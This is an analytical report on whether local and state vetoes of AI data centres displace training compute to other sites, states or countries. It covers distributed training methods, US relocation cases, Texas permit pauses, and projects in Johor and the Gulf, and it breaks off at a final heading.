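Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest went on experiments, many of which can run separately. A company that loses one large site can therefore keep its biggest run on its best remaining cluster and move those experiments elsewhere.

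### One training run across several sites

The simplest way to divide pretraining is to connect large campuses with dedicated fibre. Each campus holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of a batch of text, and calculates how each of the model's numbers should change. The campuses then average these changes over the fibre, and all of them apply the average before starting the next batch. The very frequent exchanges between neighbouring chips stay inside each campus.

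Epoch AI's 671-billion-parameter example involves about 235,000 exchanges, one per batch. A 100-day run would leave 37 seconds for each batch. At full numerical precision, each two-way exchange is about 43 trillion bits, which a dedicated link carrying 10 trillion bits a second could handle in about four seconds. The link is expensive, but a company that can pay for it could meet this timing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that companies had already used more than one data centre to train several frontier models (the most capable of their time), and cites Google's Gemini as an example.

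Low-communication methods need much less from the link. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. Every site starts with the same model and a different share of the data, and trains for H steps without contacting the others. It then measures how far its own copy has moved from the starting point. With M sites, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ_start − θ_m),

where θ_start stands for the model's numbers at the start of the round and θ_m for the numbers that site m has reached. A second calculation uses Δ, together with the direction of earlier updates, to produce a new shared model, and every site continues from there. Because the sites communicate once in H steps and not at every step, total traffic falls by a factor of H. The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

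A later version sends the model in fragments while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) also removes the need for sites to keep pace with one another. Each site sends progress reports to a central program, which collects updates from the sites that are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, and gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more data. A site that drops out can copy the current model from another site when it returns.

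The method matched ordinary training in tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters. In the longest test, on a 5-billion-parameter model, the average score on text tasks was 69.8 with eight separate groups of chips and 70.1 with ordinary training. The method also worked with two generations of Google's chips in the same run. These experiments used thousands of chips. In a simulation of the breakdowns expected among 1.2 million chips, the separate groups spent 88% of the available time on useful work, compared with 58% for an ordinary run that could continue with fewer chips after failures.

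Splitting a run between many groups may waste more compute than these results suggest. Epoch AI estimates from earlier experiments that going from one group to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5, and that 10,000 groups would need six times the compute for the same result. But Google's newer tests found that eight groups wasted less than that, and a company trying to get around a veto would probably need a handful of sites, not thousands.

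No published run has shown that low-communication pretraining works at frontier size. INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained over the internet with a basic form of DiLoCo, had 10 billion parameters and used about 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Google's longest test used about half as many, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model of that year. A 72-billion-parameter run was under way at the time. It has since succeeded, according to *Training Without a Data Centre*, a podcast page from Own Your Mind.

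Training over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier training about fivefold. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips to keep growing that fast, and considers the technical obstacles much less serious.

### Splitting a run to avoid a veto

A company could split a run across several sites if no host will accept the whole cluster, but it would then need more hosts to agree. In the earlier example, 41 feasible hosts each have an independent 5% chance of accepting, which gives a builder an 88% chance of placing a single cluster. If the company instead builds 100-megawatt sites in ten different places, and size makes no difference to a host's answer, its chances depend on how many hosts could power a site of that size. The chance that at least ten agree is 3% with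 100 such hosts, about 55% with 200, and over 99% with 400.

Splitting a cluster therefore helps only if far more places can host a small site than a large one, or if places are much more willing to host a small one. Both are plausible, since a substation with 100 megawatts to spare is easier to find than one with a gigawatt. But many American restrictions apply to quite small sites. To keep every site below New York's 50-megawatt threshold, a company would have to divide one gigawatt between at least 21 sites, and a 25-megawatt limit would require at least 41. The company would have to negotiate for land and power at each site and buy fibre to connect them, and it would lose some of the savings of a single campus.

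The multi-site training that companies have considered so far would use much larger sites. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from Epoch AI, describes a design for a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. The sites would average more than 800 megawatts, so each would be among the largest AI data centres now operating. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread training across several sites.

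Splitting a training run across sites weakens a host more after construction than before it. A host that cuts the power to a single cluster stops the run, but if the run is split across twelve equal sites using software like Google's, the other eleven continue and the company loses about a twelfth of its computing. Douillard and colleagues designed Google's system to survive broken chips, but it would handle a lost permit in much the same way. They also showed that a run can add groups of chips partway through, so the company could replace the lost site without starting again. A single host would lose most of its influence over the model, though all twelve acting together would still have a great deal.

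### Orbital and floating data centres

Some companies hope to avoid land altogether by putting computing in space. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, in November 2025 and later trained a very small language model on it. By comparison, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

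A large cluster in orbit would have to shed its heat by radiation alone and do without routine repairs, and its satellites would need very fast links to one another to pretrain a model. DiLoCo could reduce the traffic between groups of satellites, but each group would still need enough computing power to be useful. A company that moved its cluster to orbit would avoid county vetoes but still depend on a national government, because a government has to license the launch and, under the Outer Space Treaty, a satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registers it.

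Floating and underwater data centres have been much smaller than the training clusters considered here. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed container on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the American company Nautilus opened a data centre of about 7 megawatts on a barge in Stockton, California, in 2021. The barge used river water for cooling, but it was moored in a port and drew its electricity from land. A floating gigawatt cluster would need either a similar power connection to a host on land or its own power station and fuel supply.

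### Where training capacity stands today

Most of the world's known AI training capacity is in the United States. In May 2025 the country had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share below 5%. They also judge that Europe's major reported AI data centres together have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

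Epoch AI's latest list covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing hardware. The five largest are all American:

| Site | Power for computing hardware |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 megawatts |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 megawatts |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 megawatts |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 megawatts |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 megawatts |

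Malaysia ranked fifth in a slightly earlier version of the list, with a 473-megawatt site in Johor. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The list is incomplete. An earlier version with 86 sites covered about 44% of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI says most of the sites it tracks are American. China's share also depends on what one counts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, but a company can also train on chips it rents in another country.

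National totals also overstate how much capacity is available for frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI companies, and even a very large site may divide its chips among many jobs. The number of places that could host the next frontier run is therefore much smaller than the number of data centres.

The largest projects under construction will not change the ranking of countries soon. The five largest by planned capacity in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are again all American, led by a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. Epoch AI's latest list includes sites in many states, with 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. A builder turned away by one American county can therefore look for power in several other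 states before it has to consider another country.

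## Moves within one country

When a city rejects a project, the builder can sometimes keep the same land and deal with a different government. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 against Project Blue, a campus that Beale Infrastructure wanted to build on 290 acres of unincorporated Pima County southeast of the city. The plan depended on the city annexing the land and supplying reclaimed water. The county had already agreed to sell and rezone the land, so Beale kept the site and redesigned the cooling to use much less water. In December Arizona's utility regulator approved a contract for Tucson Electric Power to supply the campus with 286 megawatts.

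The council's vote kept the project from using city water, but Tucson's residents still share an electric utility with the campus, and air cooling generally takes more electricity than evaporative cooling. The city also lost the chance to write conditions into an annexation agreement.

### Memphis and Box Elder County

In 2025 SpaceXAI acquired a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of Memphis, and installed gas turbines there to supply its Colossus 2 cluster across the state line in Tennessee. In January 2026 it announced a $20 billion data centre in Southaven itself. *Bans and Moratoriums*, a policy guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes this as a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line.

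That description is only partly right. Residents and environmental groups had fought the turbines at the company's first Memphis site, but no authority there refused the company. The county health department permitted 15 turbines in July 2025, and Colossus 2 stayed in Memphis. The capacity in Southaven was additional, not relocated from Memphis. By crossing the state line, the company gained a different regulator, and Mississippi allowed it to run turbines on trailers as temporary equipment before it had an air permit. AI Now Institute is more accurate in saying that the same people breathe the air on both sides. South Memphis residents can object to a plant in Mississippi, but their own officials cannot refuse it.

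The Stratos project would put a much larger campus in Box Elder County, a thinly populated part of northwestern Utah. Governor Spencer Cox has described a first phase of about 1.5 gigawatts on less than 2,000 acres, a small part of the full plan. Many residents objected to the project, but the county commission agreed to it. In May 2026 the developers withdrew an application to convert about 1,900 acre-feet of farm water rights to industrial use, intending to file a revised one. If the campus goes ahead, the county's farmers and the communities around the Great Salt Lake will bear most of its effects on water and air.

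Tucson is the only one of these places where a government refused, and the campus stayed on the same site. No public record shows that Stratos replaced a project that another host had turned down. The three cases are good evidence that builders can find a willing authority nearby, but poor evidence of how much refused capacity moves.

### Legal ways around a local refusal

In most American states a city can zone only the land inside its limits, and the county governs the rest. A builder refused by a city can therefore choose unincorporated land next door, as Beale in effect did. A city can also change its limits. SpaceX's planned data centre at Starbase, in the far south of Texas, would stand on land that Brownsville removed from its city limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Starbase's residents, most of them connected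 to SpaceX, voted in 2025 to make it a city. If a company's employees make up most of a town, the town's consent is weak evidence of how the neighbours feel.

A state can also take the decision away from local government. Stratos went through Utah's Military Installation Development Authority, which the legislature set up to develop land around military bases. The authority has its own planning powers inside its project areas. The county had to agree at the start, but residents who later want to change the plan have to persuade a board they did not elect.

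Developers could also turn to federal land. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A county can't zone the federal government's own projects, but its power over a private company leasing federal land is less clear. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987) the Supreme Court allowed California to require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest, while suggesting that federal law might rule out state land-use planning there. A cluster on federal land may also need power lines, water and gas from outside the site, where state and local governments still have some authority.

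Congress could go further and override local refusals by statute (pre-emption), but it has not done so for data centres. Ruddock (2025), in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, describes two separate White House efforts, one to speed up data-centre permits and the other to stop states from regulating AI. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws called for federal legislation to override many of them, but excluded rules on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

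However, federal law can already override a state's refusal of a gas pipeline, and many clusters now depend on gas. New Mexico's land office refused to let a pipeline for Project Jupiter, an OpenAI and Oracle campus, cross state land. The federal energy regulator then opened a full review of the route. If it approves the pipeline, the pipeline company may be able to take the land by eminent domain. The Supreme Court held in 2021, in a case from New Jersey, that this power can extend to state-owned land.

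A builder can also split a project into parts that each fall below a legal limit. The Dutch restriction applies to data centres that cover more than 10 hectares and draw at least 70 megawatts. Each of Microsoft's three towers, approved in January 2026, stayed under that threshold, so the project did not have to move.

Project Jupiter tried something similar with air pollution and had less success. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, report that its developers proposed two gas power plants, with requested limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A plant that can emit 250 tons counts as a major source and faces stricter rules. The state's environment department calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and doubted it could enforce limits so close to the threshold. Oracle withdrew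 the turbine applications in April 2026 and proposed fuel cells, which have much lower emissions but need the same pipeline. A regulator can make this kind of splitting much harder by assessing a site on what all its parts could do together.

### The Texas pauses

Texas tried to restrict data centres across the whole state, in two steps. The first came in August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to join the grid and paused approvals of new connections until the audit was complete. This pause did not affect sites that generated all of their own electricity, because they needed no connection. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that about half of the state's planned capacity will be at sites that generate their own power, although some of those sites would also use the grid.

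On 21 September Abbott closed much of the gap by asking the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency handles air permits, which gas turbines need, and stormwater permits for construction sites. Rystad Energy concludes that developers in Texas can't avoid the restrictions by generating power on site, but this is true only while the environmental agency is also refusing permits.

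The second pause was incomplete from the start. Two campaign groups reported that within days the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres (Kern 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase Project*). Abbott's press secretary replied that the agency had approved no permits. After the groups found that some construction permits were also getting through, the agency shut down its electronic filing system and made applicants file on paper (Texas Tribune, carried by La Nación as *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

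Abbott lost re-election on 3 November. About two weeks later, before the grid operator had published its audit, the agency resumed normal reviews, ending an eight-week pause on permits. The first permit afterwards appears to have gone to SpaceX for the $24 billion Starbase project. The pause on grid connections remained in force. The audit reports were due on 10 December, and regulators were to meet about them a week later.

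Eight weeks is too short to show whether builders would leave Texas. When a site will take years to build, waiting out a brief pause usually costs less than moving, and some builders could continue other work in the meantime.

### Counting delayed and cancelled capacity

The most direct evidence on local bans is a project-by-project audit from October 2026 by SemiAnalysis, which found about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres in areas with moratoria. Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis judged only three of these projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, likely to be delayed. Most moratoria missed the site, the permit that the project still needed, or the period in which it needed one. The count excludes the Texas permit pause and any project outside a moratorium area, so it is not an estimate of everything that local opposition has stopped. A council can reject a rezoning without passing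 a moratorium, and a builder may avoid a hostile county without filing a plan.

Other estimates of delayed or cancelled capacity are much larger, but they cover failures of every kind, and a county's refusal is only one of them. Goldman Sachs thinks only half of planned capacity may materialise in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom*. The research firm Sightline Climate expects builders to delay or cancel 30% to 50% of the American capacity planned for 2026. In *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, Sims names shortages of power and electrical equipment as the main causes.

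Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work at SemiAnalysis, argue that Sightline's figure is also misleading because it gives too much weight to announcements from inexperienced developers. In the six months to June, their forecast for North American sites that the big technology companies build for themselves changed by about 1%, and their forecast for rented sites changed by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, so it has an interest in this argument, but it describes projects that support the argument. One developer announced a 5-gigawatt "Data City" with 300 megawatts to open in 2026, but satellite images later showed no work on the site.

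After the November elections, analysts estimated how much capacity was politically vulnerable. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that Orennia, an energy-data firm, found 191 gigawatts at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. An analyst at GLJ Research put the capacity immediately exposed in Texas at 13 gigawatts, according to Doan, Ford and Eckhouse in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election*. Rystad Energy gives a much smaller number for the delay from a possible new Texas pause.

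| Estimate | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 2.3 of 21 gigawatts | Projects in moratorium areas likely to be delayed, without the Texas permit pause |
| Goldman Sachs | About 50% of planned capacity | What may be built in the near term, after setbacks of all kinds |
| Sightline Climate | 30–50% of 2026 capacity | Delays and cancellations from all causes |
| Orennia | 191 gigawatts | Planned capacity facing new political risk |
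| GLJ Research | 13 gigawatts | Texas capacity immediately exposed to the new governor |
| Rystad Energy | About 3 gigawatts | Delay if a new Texas pause lasts until September 2027 |

None of these figures is a leakage rate. Leakage would be zero if the three projects in the SemiAnalysis audit opened a year late on their original sites, and 100% if their builders opened the same capacity in neighbouring counties instead. The other 18.7 gigawatts don't belong in the calculation, because the moratoria are not expected to stop them. The audit suggests that most moratoria have little effect on projects already planned, not that they push projects elsewhere.

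The steady national forecasts are also inconclusive, because they could mean that builders quickly replace the capacity they lose or that most refused projects would never have opened anyway.

### Looking for the replacements

Digital Gateway, in Prince William County, Virginia, shows how quickly it becomes hard to tell whether a blocked project has moved elsewhere. QTS and Compass planned up to 37 data centres on about 2,100 acres beside the Manassas battlefield. The county board approved the rezoning in December 2023, after a hearing that lasted more than a day. Neighbours sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the approval because the county had not advertised the hearing properly. Compass later withdrew, and QTS's part of the plan depended on the same rezoning.

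Both companies build campuses in several states, so they could have replaced the lost capacity at sites they already owned, but each would probably have expanded some of those sites anyway. No public record identifies a later campus as the substitute for Digital Gateway. Knuhtsen and colleagues list the Compass withdrawal among cancellations, almost all of which came at the announcement stage, before developers had ordered equipment or signed an agreement to connect to the grid. If they are right, there may have been little computing to replace in the near term.

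Project Jupiter was much further along, with named customers and a delivery date. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects the site's first power in 2029. If OpenAI rents chips somewhere else for those two years, some of the capacity will have moved even though Oracle is still trying to build at the original site. Neither OpenAI nor Oracle has to disclose which other contracts fill the gap.

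Applications to utilities are weak evidence of moves within a country, because developers file more of them than they intend to use. The Texas grid operator has requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record demand, and Kern notes that state law now makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. That rule doesn't reveal a duplicate in Oklahoma. The bank Jefferies found that developers often submit the same project to several utilities, according to *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД*, an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews.

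These duplicates can hide a relocation. Suppose a builder needs five sites and applies for eight. One of its preferred five is refused, so it builds on the sixth. Anyone searching for a new application after the refusal will find none, because the builder applied for the sixth site a year earlier. In Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026), an analyst at the data firm Enverus expects the backlash to make this more common, with "more shopping between jurisdictions" and longer queues. Developers already hold land for an estimated 272 gigawatts.

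Nobody appears to have measured what share of refused American data centres get built elsewhere, but analysts expect some capacity to move. Jefferies says builders are increasingly shifting projects to regions with easier permits and connections, such as Texas, where 14 gigawatts were announced in a single quarter. Tom's Hardware reports an Economist reporter's guess that the bans move data centres without preventing them. GLJ's analyst was less sure, expecting Texas projects with neither power nor permits to "probably go to Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere".

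If a veto blocks a project that already has a customer, financing and equipment on order, the builder will probably move it elsewhere, because they have a lot to gain from a second site. The builder of a speculative project may drop it instead. But if that project had little chance of opening anyway, blocking it removes little compute from the world.

### What the new governors have promised

Under a statewide limit, a developer could not avoid the rule by moving to another county in the same state. Of the 34 governors whose victories were clear by 4 November, 32 support some form of regulation or restriction and 12 support a ban or moratorium, according to Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). The only Republican among the 12 is Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, who has proposed including a temporary pause in the state's 2027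 budget.

In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to impose an immediate moratorium on data centres until the legislature passes new protections, end their tax breaks, and give communities a say over where they go. An environmental policy specialist told Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) that she can probably extend the pause on her own authority. The other two promises will probably need the legislature, where Republicans still control the Senate.

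The governors-elect of Ohio and Georgia want different policies on data centres. Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* reports that Amy Acton of Ohio would require new data centres to cover all their utility costs, use union labour and be built on old industrial sites. Builders could choose to meet those terms. Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia wants to pause construction while the state studies the effects on power bills, water and communities, so builders could not go ahead by agreeing to conditions during the pause.

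*Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas 2026) estimates that pledged pauses could cover 41% of planned American capacity. Pauses on that scale might still prevent few moves. In the earlier example of 100 feasible hosts, each with an independent 5% chance of agreeing, statewide bans that removed 41 hosts would lower a builder's chance of finding a site only from 99% to 95%. The bans would have to remove 86 hosts to lower it to about 50%.

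The bans matter more when many builders are searching at once. In the same example, the average number of willing hosts falls from five to about three, so five builders who each need one site would usually not find enough. Planned capacity is also an imperfect measure of how many feasible hosts there are. A ban in Texas would remove many large sites with gas and land, while a ban in Maine would remove very little, since builders had planned less than 5 megawatts there.

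Statewide refusals may send clusters to the states where voters object to them least. Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that Morgan Stanley expects new state rules to "split the country" into open and closed areas. The news agency's voter poll found more support for local data centres in Wyoming, West Virginia, Louisiana and Mississippi than in most states, although most voters opposed them in red and blue states alike.

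Temporary pauses give builders less reason to move. Rystad Energy expects a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 to delay about 3 gigawatts of capacity. Extending it by a year would delay more than 10 gigawatts, but most of the delayed capacity would still be running by the end of 2030. Morning Energy estimates that a year's delay costs under $1 million per megawatt before construction, and $8.4 million to $14.7 million once the chips have arrived and stand idle. The lower figure seems to leave out postponed income, but it helps explain why a builder might keep an empty site until the rules change.

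Rules about cost may last longer than the pauses. From January 2027, Virginia will require new large customers to commit to 14 years of grid service and post up to $1.5 million per megawatt in collateral, or $150 million for a 100-megawatt cluster. Rystad Energy finds that states with more than half of planned capacity already have such rules, and that pending or promised rules would raise the share to about three-quarters. A builder gains nothing by moving to avoid these terms if the next state has them too.

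## Moves abroad: Johor, the Gulf and remote regions

A builder blocked in too many American states could go abroad. The best-known example of such a move is from Singapore to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. Singapore's government stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and builders put billions of dollars into Johor over the following years.

### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

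By 2019 Singapore had spent about a decade building data centres, and they were straining the city-state's land, water and electricity. The government paused new construction until 2022, then allowed only limited growth. It allotted about 80 megawatts to four applicants in 2023 and promised at least 300 more in 2024, compared with about 1.4 gigawatts already running. Builders who wanted more capacity had to look outside Singapore.

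Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Johor as by far the largest beneficiary of the pause and puts its gain at $35 billion. Investors included Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba. JLL, a property consultancy, calculates that projects under construction or in planning would bring Johor to 7,000 megawatts, eight times its present capacity, which implies a little under 900 megawatts now. Sunway University in Malaysia says Johor's data centres require far more electricity than that, up to 3,800 megawatts, according to ABC Color's *Malasia apuesta por convertirse en el 'hub' de centros de datos* (2026). That figure probably includes power for centres that have not opened.

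The $35 billion does not measure leakage. Suppose the pause kept 500 megawatts out of Singapore and builders put all of it in Johor. The leakage rate would be 100%, but the pause would account for only a fourteenth of the 7,000 megawatts. Singapore could not have hosted most of the rest under any policy, because 7,000 megawatts is roughly the whole country's average electricity demand.

Much of the investment in Malaysia also came after Singapore's pause had ended. Dialogue Earth's *Can Malaysia’s AI data centres go green?* (2025) reports that Malaysia has announced $23.4 billion of data-centre investment since 2023, with another $35.2 billion to follow. By 2023 Singapore was accepting applications again, though it was offering very little capacity, and the AI boom had begun.

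Malaysia had its own attractions, including cheap land, labour and electricity. Fakti.bg's *Google to Invest $15 Billion in Malaysia* also lists tax incentives, citing the Associated Press. Chinese demand was another cause. American export controls keep the best AI chips out of China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent them in Malaysia. Dialogue Earth mentions an investigation into one accused of doing so through third parties. A Chinese company with that motive would have wanted a site outside China regardless of Singapore's decision.

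Even so, the pause almost certainly moved some capacity. Companies could serve Singapore from Johor with hardly any added delay, and few other places combined such short delays with so much land, which makes Johor a special case. It is closer to Singapore than many American suburbs are to their city, so the move resembles Project Blue's in Tucson more than a move from Texas to Abu Dhabi. Singapore also imposed its pause before anyone was building today's large AI clusters, so most of what it turned away at first would have been ordinary cloud computing.

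### Johor's own restrictions

Johor has since begun to refuse projects itself. Its government introduced stricter vetting in 2024 and now requires builders to show where their electricity will come from. Late in 2025 it announced that it would no longer approve Tier 1 or Tier 2 data centres. These can use up to 50 million litres of water a day, about 200 times as much as Tier 3 or Tier 4 sites, according to CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’*.

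Banning lower-tier data centres is an odd way to save water, because the industry's usual tiers describe how well a data centre can keep running when equipment fails, not how it cools its servers. Large cloud companies mostly build to the higher standards already, so the ban may exclude few of the biggest projects. It could catch a training cluster that saves money by going without backup equipment, but the builder could comply by adding it.

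Malaysia's federal government also screens data centres. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February 2026 that for about two years it had been turning away those unrelated to AI. Analysts told CNA that the government had not defined an AI data centre, and that almost any operator could claim to run one after installing a few suitable chips. If the screening works, it reserves Malaysia's land and power for AI facilities, which are the ones that someone worried about model risk would most want a host to refuse.

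That same month, residents protested in Iskandar Puteri, in southern Johor, against a 300-megawatt complex that the Chinese company ZDATA was building. Reuters reported that it was the country's first protest of its kind. About 20,000 people live near the site. CNA's reporter found thick dust on cars and windows, and some residents blamed the complex for a drop in water pressure, which ZDATA denied. The residents' committee wanted compensation for medical bills and higher electricity costs. Its head, Ramli Paiman, nonetheless supports the data-centre boom and hopes it will provide jobs for his children or grandchildren.

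The builders responded with concessions. ZDATA put up dust barriers and changed its piling equipment to reduce noise, and residents got free car washes. These measures cost very little compared with a 300-megawatt data centre, so they gave the company no reason to leave. Residents of Kota Damansara, outside Kuala Lumpur, achieved more. After they protested in July against a three-storey data centre beside their homes, the developer withdrew its planning application to reconsider both the site and the project, ABC Color reports.

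If Malaysia becomes much more selective, builders may move again. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that his company was already receiving more enquiries about Thailand, though he still considered Johor among the most stable locations. Thailand's investment board approved 36 data-centre projects worth about $23 billion in 2025, according to Asia Sentinel's *Southeast Asia’s Race For Data Farms Stresses Resources*. Those approvals came before the protests in Johor, so Thailand was growing quickly even without capacity displaced from Malaysia. Asia Sentinel also reports that Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, took Singapore's overflow. Residents there have complained of water supply interruptions as data centres expanded, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Google вложит $15 млрд в дата-центры Малайзии* (2026).

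### Dublin and Amsterdam

A refusal can take effect slowly, as it did in Ireland. Despite the grid operator's halt on new connections around Dublin, data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the national statistics office. Companies that already had connections kept adding servers. Builders without a connection were already having to look elsewhere, but Dublin's continued growth could have hidden this from anyone comparing Ireland with its rivals in those years.

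Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer paused new data centres in July 2019 and replaced the pause a year later with limits on growth. Builders could still use other parts of the Netherlands, such as the farmland north of the city, where Microsoft and Google have large campuses. The national limits of 2022 followed a dispute over Meta's plan for a very large site at Zeewolde. Meta suspended that plan in March 2022, after opponents did well in local elections. Earlier that month, it had announced a big campus at Talavera de la Reina in Spain. Meta chose the Spanish site before it gave up on Zeewolde, although the timing makes it look like a replacement.

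### Gulf projects on paper and under construction

The Gulf states could in principle take far larger clusters than Johor has so far. Many reports make the Gulf projects sound closer to completion than they are, partly because they confuse two projects in the United Arab Emirates, the UAE-US AI Campus and its first phase, Stargate UAE. The campus is a planned 26-square-kilometre site near Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of data centres. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster now under construction, but the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, gives its size as 5 gigawatts. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), a commentary in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, notes that everything beyond the first phase is still only planned.

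Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain, the kingdom's main AI company, in May 2025. Humain announced targets of 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030 and about 6 gigawatts by 2034.

| Project | Who owns or leads it | Announced capacity | First capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | G42, an Emirati AI company | 5 gigawatts | Stargate UAE is the first phase |
| Stargate UAE | G42, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank | 1 gigawatt | 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
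| Humain | Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund | About 6 gigawatts by 2034 | Two sites of up to 100 megawatts each, due in early 2026 |

In June 2026 the developers still expected the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus to open before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described it in October as almost finished. Even if it opens on time, only 4% of the campus's announced capacity will be in operation.

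Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, so the company has very close ties to the government that approves its projects. G42's American partners will provide the chips and software and use some of the capacity. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said the cluster will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, another Reuters report, published in The Straits Times. That would be inference for Emirati users rather than training, so Stargate UAE may do less to replace a refused American training cluster than its size suggests. Humain also plans to serve foreign customers, and in November 2025 it announced a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI.

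### Why builders went to the Gulf

Power is the main attraction. The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and data centres used only 3 of those, according to figures from the research firm Wood Mackenzie cited by The National. A 1-gigawatt cluster running at full load would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year, three times what all the country's data centres use now, and the full campus would use a quarter of what the whole country uses. No grid has that much to spare, so the UAE has to build new power stations. It is adding a 1-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centres, and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should supply another gigawatt day and night from 2027.

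State-backed companies plan power generation, transmission lines and much of the demand together, and according to The National, this coordination is harder for competitors to copy than cheap energy. The advantage is mostly in obtaining power, since the Carnegie study found that construction after approval was hardly faster in the UAE than in the United States.

Gulf governments can also finance sites that a private builder would have to borrow for. The Middle East Institute counts four Gulf funds among the world's ten largest sovereign wealth funds. In return for access to American technology, the UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. The arrangement therefore increases capacity in both countries, which makes it a poor example of computing moving abroad.

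Companies and analysts rarely cite local opposition as a reason for building abroad. The closest example is a late 2024 report in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, which said that power shortages and burdensome regulation were pushing AI companies abroad and that the Gulf's lighter permitting was an attraction. Its examples included federal regulators' decision against expanding an Amazon data centre that drew power from a nuclear plant, and a site that Meta reportedly gave up because a rare species of bee lived nearby. Both were real obstacles to building in America, but neither was a refusal by local residents.

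That was before the large wave of American local restrictions in 2026, so the motives may have changed since. The Gulf deals can't be evidence of such a change, however, because the companies announced Stargate UAE and the Humain projects in 2025.

### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

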